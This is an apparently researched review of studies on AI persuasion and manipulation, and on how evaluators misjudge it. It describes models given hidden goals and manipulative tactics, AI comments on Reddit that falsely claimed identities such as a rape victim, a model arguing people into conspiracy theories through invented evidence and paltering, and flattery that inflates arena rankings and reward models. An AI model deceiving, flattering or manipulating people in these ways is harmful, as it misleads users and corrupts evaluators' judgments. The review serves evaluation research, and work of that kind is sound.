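The policy participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, typically a strong one with side effects and a milder, safer one. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

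- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Hidden goal only.** The model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.
- **Information cards.** Participants in this control group turned over cards that favoured one side, and didn't talk to the model.

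Conversations had at least five exchanges. Afterwards, the researchers recorded whether people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option had moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. They also recorded whether people who leaned the other way had switched sides.

Participants were also asked to act. They could sign a petition, ask to speak to a financial or health adviser, or put bonus money at stake by donating it to a campaign group, investing it or giving it up for a trial of the supplement. The bonuses were small, for example £3 in the British policy experiment. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, as participants learned in a debriefing with a video and a compulsory quiz.

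### Results by subject

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking to the model that was told to manipulate, and 328 didn't, so the odds were 0.96. With the cards, the numbers were 99 and 489, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

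In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second for the model with only a hidden goal. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger view | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Switched sides | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
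| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Put money at stake | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model did best in finance and worst in health, where the version with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views. Much of this difference comes from the cards, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people are easier to manipulate about money than about health. After reading the cards alone, 58 percent of people strengthened their view in health, compared with 47 percent in policy and 17 percent in finance. After a conversation with the model told to manipulate, the figures were 59 percent in health, 56 percent in policy and 49 percent in finance. By this measure, finance had the largest odds ratio but the smallest share of people who strengthened their view.

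Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they were presented as reviews from other users, and that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics made it less engaging. When given only a hidden goal, the model scored 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable in health and 4.3 in policy, and participants found it more repetitive in health. The low health results may therefore reflect strong cards, cautious training or real resistance to bad advice, and the experiments can't separate these explanations. A developer that reported only the health results could make the model look almost harmless.

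### Results by country

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign, seek advice or stake money, although fewer of them strengthened their views. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of 12 comparisons in the full results, though the figure in the paper's text is nine of 14.

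The researchers combined all three conditions when they compared countries, so these figures don't isolate the AI's effect. If Indian participants signed more petitions after reading cards as well as after talking to a chatbot, they were more willing to sign, but not necessarily more susceptible to AI. The results are still a good reason to test a model in each country where a company sells it, because an evaluator who had tested only in Britain could easily have misjudged how often Indian users would act on what they heard.

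### Manipulative tactics and success

In the policy experiments, an AI judge looked for eight tactics in the model's replies, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. The second figure matters for ordinary products because a company might tell a sales chatbot to promote something without mentioning manipulation.

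These rates are approximate. The judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched non-experts' labels only 57 percent of the time on a set of difficult cases.

The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, yet it was not significantly more successful on any of the four policy outcomes. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those in which the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media tended to change beliefs more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

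In finance and health, instructions to manipulate did help on three of eight outcomes. The researchers didn't count tactics in those two areas, so nobody knows whether the tactics were responsible.

An evaluator therefore can't substitute a count of manipulative tactics for a measurement of beliefs, or the reverse. Counting tactics alone would make the model told to manipulate look several times more dangerous to policy participants than it was, and measuring beliefs alone would miss the attempts that failed.

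### Two tests on one Reddit forum

Some researchers have suggested that ethical limits hide much of what models can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research organization Forethought, supports this with two results from the forum ChangeMyView that measure different things. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile. University of Zurich researchers reported about the 98th for AI comments they secretly posted on the forum itself. Both figures are accurate, but Linch is wrong to treat the Zurich model as GPT-4o alone.

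OpenAI collected old posts and human replies that had been persuasive, then had its models reply to the same posts. People graded the replies from 1 to 5, in about 3,000 evaluations. GPT-4o scored 78.1 percent, which is the chance that a random reply from the model was graded higher than a random human one. By December 2024, a newer version of GPT-4o scored between 80 and 90 percent. The test measures perceived persuasiveness, because nobody was deceived or had to change their mind.

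The Zurich team posted comments from undisclosed accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 and counted the deltas, the forum's marks for replies that change a user's mind. The researchers, who remain anonymous, reported the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three versions of the AI:

| Version | Models | Comments that earned a delta | Percentile among users |
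|---|---|---|---|
| Generic: saw only the post | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% | 98th |
| Personalised: also had the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | The same three | 18.0% | 99th |
| Community style: trained on comments that had won deltas | GPT-4o | 9.0% | 88th |

Human comments earned a delta 2.7 percent of the time. A mixture of three companies' models reached the 98th percentile, and the only version built on GPT-4o alone reached the 88th. For every post, the system wrote 16 drafts and posted the one an AI judge selected.

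### The scandal

The Zurich team tried to change the minds of people who had not agreed to take part, on a forum that bans undisclosed AI. The researchers told its moderators only in March 2025, when the experiment was over, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. In *META*, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed comments in which the AI had posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said that the ethics commission had approved values-based arguments, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

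The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that one of them had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and at first argued against suppressing the results. Reddit made formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university told Research Live that the researchers then decided not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

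The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum and without experimenting on anyone. The ethical comparison is fair, but OpenAI's design couldn't show whether a reply changed the poster's mind. A trial with consenting participants could have provided that evidence, though people who know they are in a study may argue less seriously than people defending a view they chose to post.

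### What could explain the gap

The different yardsticks could account for the whole gap. OpenAI compared single replies. The Zurich team compared the AI's average success with the averages of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year. Even an excellent writer produces some weak replies and loses many single comparisons, but these failures matter less in an average. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve, and AI replies vary as much as human ones, the two measures are:

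**chance of beating a human reply = Φ(d / √2)**

**rank among human writers = Φ(d / √s)**

- d is the AI's average lead, in standard deviations of single human replies.
- s is the share of the variation in human replies that comes from some people being better writers than others.
- Φ (phi) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

If d is 1.09, the AI beats a random human reply 78 percent of the time, as in OpenAI's test. The same AI ranks at the 99th percentile of writers if differences between writers account for a fifth of the variation (s = 0.2), and at the 94th if they account for half. The value of s on the forum is unknown, but an AI can score 78 on one measure and 98 on the other with no change in how persuasive it is.

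The confusion could affect a risk rating, because OpenAI used the 95th percentile as its threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion. Someone who compared the Zurich figure with that threshold would wrongly conclude that the models had passed it. The human baselines also differed, since OpenAI compared its models with replies that had already persuaded someone, while most of the human comments in the Zurich baseline had failed to persuade.

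The Zurich figure may also be too high because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, excluding deleted posts would have raised the success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 percent, which is still well above the human rate, though the two counts may not follow the same rules. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program*, also object that the design didn't control for bots and trolls among the posters.

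Personalisation explains very little. It added 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the generic version still reached the 98th percentile. Personal information also barely helped in the *Science* trial.

Freedom to lie is harder to assess. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?*. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, in 42.9 percent of them, and appealed to personal experience, which it couldn't have had, in 64.7 percent. At least some of the models had instructions to disregard ethics.

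Inventing personal experiences may well have helped the AI persuade people on Reddit, since readers can check a statistic but not a stranger's childhood. In the *Science* trial, telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, but inventing facts about housing policy is different from posing as a survivor of abuse. The public data doesn't identify which version wrote which comment, so nobody can compare success rates with and without the lies. Researchers could test this on consenting adults by letting the AI invent a life story in a random half of the conversations and debriefing everyone at the end, though the topics would have to be much milder than the ones the AI lied about on Reddit.

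## Why people misjudge persuasion, as judges and as targets

OpenAI had people grade arguments in its ChangeMyView test. Such grades measure persuasion only if the arguments people rate highly are also the ones that change minds. Evaluators make the same assumption when they judge from a transcript how persuasive a model was. Researchers who study political campaigns and health advertising have tested this assumption repeatedly, and have mostly found that people's ratings are a poor guide to which messages change minds, even when the raters write persuasive messages for a living. People are also bad at noticing when someone has persuaded them.

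### Professionals who predict little better than chance

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 political issues. One, from a group that wants to legalize cannabis, cited a Gallup poll in which 66 percent of Americans agreed. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers measured the messages' effects by randomly assigning 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asking everyone for their opinions.

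The researchers then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance, even though 91 percent of the professionals said they worked directly on messaging. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers corrected for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better. Long experience and expertise in the issue didn't help either.

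Stafford, citing an interview with Broockman in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, notes that the professionals didn't even agree with one another. If they had shared a mistaken theory of persuasion, they would have made the same mistakes. Stafford suspects that campaign staff, who tend to be young and highly political, confuse what persuades them with what persuades a swing voter.

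Some of the poor accuracy may come from the experiment. It produced 67,215 answers, or fewer than 400 per message, so the researchers could measure each message's effect only roughly. Even a perfect forecaster would sometimes have disagreed with the measured ranking. But *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) also found it hard to predict which campaign advertisements would persuade. It analysed 617 advertisements with more than 500,000 respondents, which is about twice as many respondents per advertisement as the first experiment had answers per message.

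Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, behavioural-science practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, although all three groups overestimated the messages' effects. The two results are easier to reconcile if experts know roughly how much a message can achieve but not which message will achieve the most. Experts would then be useful for judging whether a claimed effect is plausible, but much less useful for ranking transcripts.

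### How ratings can be right about people and wrong about messages

Advertisers and health agencies often ask a sample of the audience to rate draft messages, and use the highest-rated one. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measured effect. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of cases, which O'Keefe could not distinguish from guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between how messages ranked by rating and how they ranked by measured effect was close to zero (−0.05).

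Another well-known result seems to contradict this. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of messages' effectiveness and attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that ratings are useful for choosing messages.

Both findings can be true because most of the correlations behind the 0.41 compare people, while O'Keefe compared messages. In the comparisons between people, someone who rates a message highly tends to have a more favourable attitude afterwards than someone who rates it poorly. Suppose three people read message A about the street closure and three others read message B. Each person rates the message they read from 1 to 10, and the researchers measure how many points their attitude shifts.

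| | Ratings | Average rating | Shifts in attitude | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |
| Message B | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |

For each message, the people who rated it higher also shifted their views further, with a correlation of 1. But message B has a higher average rating than message A and only half the effect, so a campaign that trusted the ratings would choose the less persuasive message.

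Pooling everyone's answers doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the correlation across all six people is close to zero (−0.06), which might make a researcher suspicious. But if the readers of B had given ratings of 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 and shifted by 3, 5 and 7 points, the correlation would be 0.83, far stronger than the one Dillard and colleagues found. B would still have the higher average rating (6.5 against 6) and the smaller average effect (5 points against 6).

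People's ratings of messages could also correlate with their later behavior even if the messages had no effect. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker will find it stupid. Six months later the first smoker is more likely to have quit, so the ratings will have predicted quitting even if the advertisement influenced neither smoker.

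### The case for ratings

Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, replied to O'Keefe in 2018 that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. The claim of efficiency is the easiest to accept, since one person can rate many messages in a sitting. Kim and Cappella (2019), in *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages*, developed a procedure that assigns messages to raters at random, so that a message doesn't score well merely because its raters were sympathetic.

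There is also some evidence that these ratings are valid. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either anti-vaping advertisements or control videos over three weeks. The advertisements were rated higher than the control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who watched the advertisements were less susceptible to vaping at the last. Questions about whether a video would affect behaviour predicted susceptibility better than questions about how the viewer took in the message. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) reported five earlier studies that also supported the view that finding a message effective leads to persuasion, rather than the reverse.

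However, the vaping trial compared advertisements with control videos, while a campaign usually has to choose between several serious drafts. Ratings may easily separate a good message from an irrelevant one and still fail at this harder choice. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In pre-tests, people rated several short messages as more persuasive than a control message. When the researchers tested four messages on new participants, all four raised intentions to follow health guidance compared with no message, but none was consistently better than a standard public health message.

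Chance errors in the measured effects also make judges' ratings look less accurate than they are. If the true difference between two messages is half the standard error of the measured difference, the better message comes out ahead in only 69 percent of experiments. A judge who always knew which message was better would then score 69 percent, so O'Keefe's 58 percent is not as poor as it looks.

Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because another imperfect measure does much better. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, cite later work by O'Keefe in which differences in measured attitudes matched the direction of differences in behaviour in 82 percent of comparisons. Many of those studies may have taken both measures from the same people, which would make the measures agree more often. And in the British petition trials,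 the AI versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Even so, asking people what they think of the issue seems to be a much better test of persuasion than asking what they think of the message.

This better test can be cheap for written messages. Tappin and Hewitt assume $0.75 per survey respondent and $1,000 to produce each message, so producing two messages and comparing them with 900 respondents would cost $2,675. If the test led a health campaign with a $105,000 budget to choose a message that was 10 percent more effective, the campaign would influence about 33,000 people instead of 30,500, even after paying for the test. They chose the 10 percent only as an illustration. A test with 900 people could easily favor the wrong message if the two were close in effectiveness.

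Some AI researchers already account for this. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* measured attitudes because, as its introduction points out, people can think better of a message without changing their minds. Ratings would still be a reasonable first check for large differences, such as between an AI and a layperson, but they are a poor basis for ranking leading models, whose effects may differ by only a point or two. No one seems to have repeated O'Keefe's review with AI models in place of messages, so the 58 percent figure may not apply exactly to models.

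### The belief that only other people are swayed

People who rate a message may think about its effect on others instead of on themselves, and they tend to expect the effect on others to be larger. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this tendency the third-person effect in 1983. He began with a story from the Second World War, in which Japanese forces dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. The soldiers' commanders withdrew the unit the next day. Davison found no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but they had apparently affected the white officers, who feared what the soldiers might do. In small experiments, he then found the same general tendency with political messages and advertising.

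The gap alone doesn't show whether people underestimate the effect on themselves, overestimate the effect on others, or do both. In Broockman and colleagues' study, laypeople overestimated how persuadable other people were, which supports the second explanation. An evaluator with the same tendency would overrate a model's influence on the public while feeling safe from it.

Research on the bias blind spot gives more direct evidence that people misjudge themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, who introduced the term in 2002, found that people saw themselves as less prone than others to a range of common biases. In one study, they told participants who had just rated themselves as better than average that people tend to do this, and asked whether the tendency had affected their ratings. About a quarter said it had. Most insisted that their ratings were accurate, and some thought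 they had been too modest.

Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their actions but judge themselves by looking inward. Someone who doesn't remember being biased concludes that they weren't. The same reasoning would fail with persuasion, because a person who accepts a well-argued claim usually feels they have learned something. Asking participants whether an AI influenced them is therefore risky, and it is riskier for evaluators to ask themselves the same question.

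### Help and advice that people accept too easily

People may notice little of the influence an AI writing tool has on them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with AI, notes that the users were often unaware of the model's influence.

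Jakesch and colleagues used a version of GPT-3, and the assistant never had to argue for anything, so their result is weak evidence of how persuasive current models are. It still shows that an evaluator who looks only for arguments can miss persuasion. Such an evaluator would have found only half-finished sentences in the transcript, many of which the participants had accepted as their own.

People can check and approve AI-assisted text that misrepresents them to others. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared how readers saw the same writers through their own words and through AI-assisted text. The writers had edited and approved the AI-assisted versions, but these still gave readers a distorted picture of the writers and their opinions. Perhaps the writers missed the distortion because they knew what they meant and read it into the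 words.

Bad advice is easier to study because researchers can check it against a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, an AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how much its record affected people's trust.

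When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong adviser 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive in the no-feedback condition, so the wrong adviser's higher figure is probably not meaningful. Without feedback, then, four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong did not make people noticeably more careful.

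Participants relied on the AI heavily from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people followed the AI 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent, with feedback in both cases. The first experiment's participants were 123 psychology students, and the researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, so experts would probably do better in their own field. But for most political and personal questions, users can't quickly look up an answer to check the AI's advice.

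### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

A target's good opinion of an AI is not evidence that the AI was honest. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments on conspiracy beliefs with 3,996 Americans. In the first, they used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the participant's chosen theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Across all four experiments, an automated fact-check classed 91 percent of the theories participants believed as false.

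Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the model had argued into a theory, and by 0.37 among people it had argued out of one. People also felt that the model arguing for the theory had given them more new information (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14 for the model arguing against it) and had made stronger arguments. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased, although 26.5 percent of the claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8 percent of the claims against them.

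The difference in trust is small, about 0.09 standard deviations, and in the second experiment it fell just short of statistical significance. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the difference. One sentence, about all four experiments combined, reports higher trust and ratings among people whom the model argued out of a theory, but the abstract and discussion report the opposite. The safer conclusion is that being misled did not make people trust AI less.

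Costello and colleagues suggest that participants gave better ratings to the model that argued for a theory because it was agreeing with them. They had chosen theories they already half believed, so a model that argued against the theory was challenging their judgement. They saw the model that argued for it as more collaborative. A user who rates chatbots by how pleasant and informative they are could therefore prefer the one that misleads them.

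Checking individual facts would not have protected these people either. In their first two experiments, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. The model could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a tactic known as paltering. A judge who marks each claim as true or false would give such a conversation a good score.

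An evaluator who looks only at what people are willing to post can also miss most of a change in belief. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for a theory, it raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could have been chance. When the models argued against a theory, that share fell by 23.9 points. The researchers think people may be more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

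After the first experiment's participants were told about the deception and another model corrected the false claims in a second conversation, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. Like the quiz players who saw the right answers, they could correct their mistakes once they had reliable information from outside the original conversation.

### Arguing back and being warned

People may also be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. In an interview, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes a series of experiments on this (Tomaino 2026, in *From People to Prompts*). Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued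 back less and changed their minds more.

Tomaino and co-author Sunghan Jung attribute this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. Many participants in their pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed in advance or that it couldn't hold a real opinion, so they saw little point in arguing. Without objections of their own to defend, they were more open to the other side. People might argue harder about immigration than about exercise. But if the finding holds for immigration too, the trials that didn't tell participants whether their partner was human may understate how persuasive a chatbot is when people know it's a chatbot.

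Arguing back also carries risks. An MIT Sloan article describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who used a language model on a business case and tried to check its suggestions. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. The article recommends checking answers outside the chat and training staff to recognize an AI's persuasion tactics. Of these studies, this one comes closest to an evaluator's position, because the consultants were professionals who were looking for mistakes at the time.

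Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side of an issue. All participants then talked to a model that tried to change their political views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in attitudes by an estimated 48 percent. Also telling people which side the model would take added no detectable benefit. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

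The reduction is less certain than that figure makes it seem. The warning reduced the change by about 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved by 8.4 points on average. That is a reduction of a quarter instead of a half, probably because the two averages weight the two experiments differently. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test a model that gave balanced or helpful information, so the warning may have made people more stubborn in general instead of better at spotting one-sided arguments. And the AI in the American election study still persuaded people who knew its purpose.

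In two experiments with biased writing suggestions, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, found that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Readers who know that an argument is one-sided can look for the other side, but a suggestion that already feels like their own sentence is harder to resist.

### Flattery as seen by its target and by others

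Onlookers have an advantage over targets in judging flattery. In experiments that the psychologist Roos Vonk published in 2002, people who were flattered judged the flatterer more favourably than observers did. Vonk attributed this mainly to vanity, since the targets wanted to believe the compliments and the observers had nothing to gain from believing them.

People can like a flatterer even when they recognize the flattery, so recognizing it may not be enough to resist it. In a 1997 experiment, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that praised some of them. The researchers told one group beforehand that the praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work. Compared with people who received neutral feedback, this group still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more. They responded much like those who believed the praise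 was sincere.

This small experiment used a simple program, but newer studies suggest that agreeable behaviour helps language models persuade. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattering the other person was the strategy most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, and persuaders may have flattered people more when they were already coming round. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 agreed with people more often than human persuaders did and exchanged more pleasantries, and people found its conversations more pleasant. The humans were better at asking questions. GPT-4 also wrote eight sentences for every two from a human, so its agreeable behaviour may have had little to do with its success.

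Observers have a harder task when the flatterer is skilled. Organizational psychologists study this as political skill, the ability to understand people at work and use that understanding to influence them. In 2005, Gerald Ferris and colleagues published a widely used questionnaire that measures four parts of it: social astuteness, interpersonal influence, networking ability and apparent sincerity, which means seeming sincere whatever one's actual motives.

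In 2007, Darren Treadway, Ferris and colleagues compared what employees said they did to win their supervisors' favour with how the supervisors saw that behaviour. Supervisors were less likely to see the efforts of politically skilled employees as manipulative. They also rated employees lower on cooperation when they noticed the ingratiation, so clumsy flattery could backfire. Counting only obvious flattery would therefore miss many of the employees who used it successfully.

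The same could happen with AI models. An evaluator who searches transcripts for lavish compliments will catch a model that calls every business plan brilliant. A model that raises one small criticism before endorsing the plan might seem more honest and have more influence. This is conjecture, because the research on political skill concerns colleagues who see each other every day and know each other's reputations and facial expressions. But researchers could easily test it by having a model flatter people crudely or subtly, then comparing what observers notice with what the targets do.

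### Whether poor judges know that they are poor

Evaluators who are bad at reading people may not know it, and may not seek help even when told. In a 2014 study, Oliver Sheldon, David Dunning and Daniel Ames tested people's emotional intelligence, the ability to recognize and manage emotions. The lowest scorers greatly overestimated how well they had done. When the researchers told them their results, they tended to dismiss the test as inaccurate or irrelevant, and they were less interested than the top scorers in buying a book on the subject or paying for coaching.

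Part of this pattern would appear even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own ability. Suppose people had no idea how good they were and everyone guessed that they were better than 65 percent of others. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 52 points, and the top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 22. Ames and Lara Kammrath found something close to this in 2004, when they compared people's scores on tests of reading others with their confidence in that ability. Scores and confidence were only weakly related, while more narcissistic people were more confident.

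In both cases, the practical problem for evaluators is that confidence is a poor guide to skill. None of these studies tested the common stereotype that technical staff are worse at reading people, so they don't show that AI evaluators are. Hiring charming evaluators might not solve the problem either, since political professionals were bad at predicting the effects of messages in their own field.

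Whether an evaluator is an onlooker or a target may matter more than their personality. An evaluator who reads transcripts of other people's conversations is an onlooker and should find flattery easier to see. One who tests a model by chatting with it is a target, and the model may agree with them, praise their questions and supply more facts than they can check. Many evaluators do both, and they may not realize that the impression they form while chatting is less reliable. The experiments on flattery make this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on professional AI evaluators.

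Before its next persuasion trial, a company or institute could randomly assign some of its staff to talk to the models and others to read the transcripts, and ask everyone to predict which model will change the most minds. This would add little to the cost of the trial, and the results would show which group predicted better and whether either did better than chance.

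## How flattery raises scores when users are the judges

Ordinary users judge AI models far more often than professional evaluators do, through preference ratings that companies use to compare and train models. A user who enjoys a compliment may rate the reply more highly for it, so sycophancy can raise a model's score. The score then reflects the model's social skill, but evaluators mistake that skill for general quality.

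### How votes become a score

The best-known public ranking is LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Rankings like this turn votes into ratings with the Elo formula, which chess organizations also use to rank players:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))**

P is the chance that a voter prefers model A, and R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. P depends only on the difference between the ratings. Models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of the time.

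Suppose two models are equally accurate and win equally often. The developer of model A then trains it to praise each question and avoid contradicting the user. One voter in ten now picks A because of its manner, while the others still split evenly, so A wins 10 + 45 = 55 percent of the votes. The rating formula converts this into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45), or about 35 points, even though A is no more accurate than before. A slightly worse model that would otherwise win only 45 percent of the time could win about half the votes in the same way.

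Collecting more votes doesn't solve this problem. With 2,000 votes between two models, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, or 15 rating points. The ranking would therefore correctly show A's lead as real, but the lead reflects only how much people like the answers.

Voters can also overlook mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Surge AI, which sells training data, argues that LMArena's voters don't check facts and have no incentive to be careful. It has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes, but it is right that few people will research a tax question before voting on the answer.

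When voters can't check an answer, they can only choose the one that convinces them more, so LMArena must measure persuasion to some extent. How much depends on what voters ask, because someone who requests a limerick can judge it well, and a programmer can run the code.

### Correcting for style

The ranking's operators have tried to separate style from content. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena corrected for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings and bold type, and the order of the models changed. A correction of this kind adds a term to the formula:

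**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s) / 400))**

Here, s is the number of points A's style adds to its lead over B, estimated from many votes. If A wins 60 percent of the time, its uncorrected lead is about 70 points. If 50 of those points come from A's answers being longer, the corrected lead is 20, and A should win only about 53 percent of the time against answers of the same length.

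LMArena, now Arena, later added corrections for emoji count and for how positive or negative an answer sounds, after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking from 2025 that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

These corrections adjust for features that a computer can detect in the text. Flattery is harder to detect because it depends on the facts. "Your plan is sound" is flattery only if the plan is bad. A model could write short, plain answers without emojis, tell every user that they are right, and keep its whole advantage. The corrections can also remove credit for real quality, since an answer may be longer because it mentions an important exception. The estimates of s come from votes on answers that differed in many ways at once, so they don't isolate the effect of style as an experiment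 would.

A developer can also tune a model specifically to win votes. In April 2025 LMArena ranked an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the ranking and tightened its rules.

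The dispute was about disclosure, because people who saw the score could reasonably think it described the model they could download. The statement doesn't explain what made the experimental version appealing, so the case doesn't prove that flattery won the votes. It does show that a company can optimize a model for preference separately from the one it releases to the public.

### How votes become training

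Preference ratings also shape how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company typically trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The chatbot then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the preference model learns to score agreement highly and the chatbot learns to agree, even though nobody intended it.

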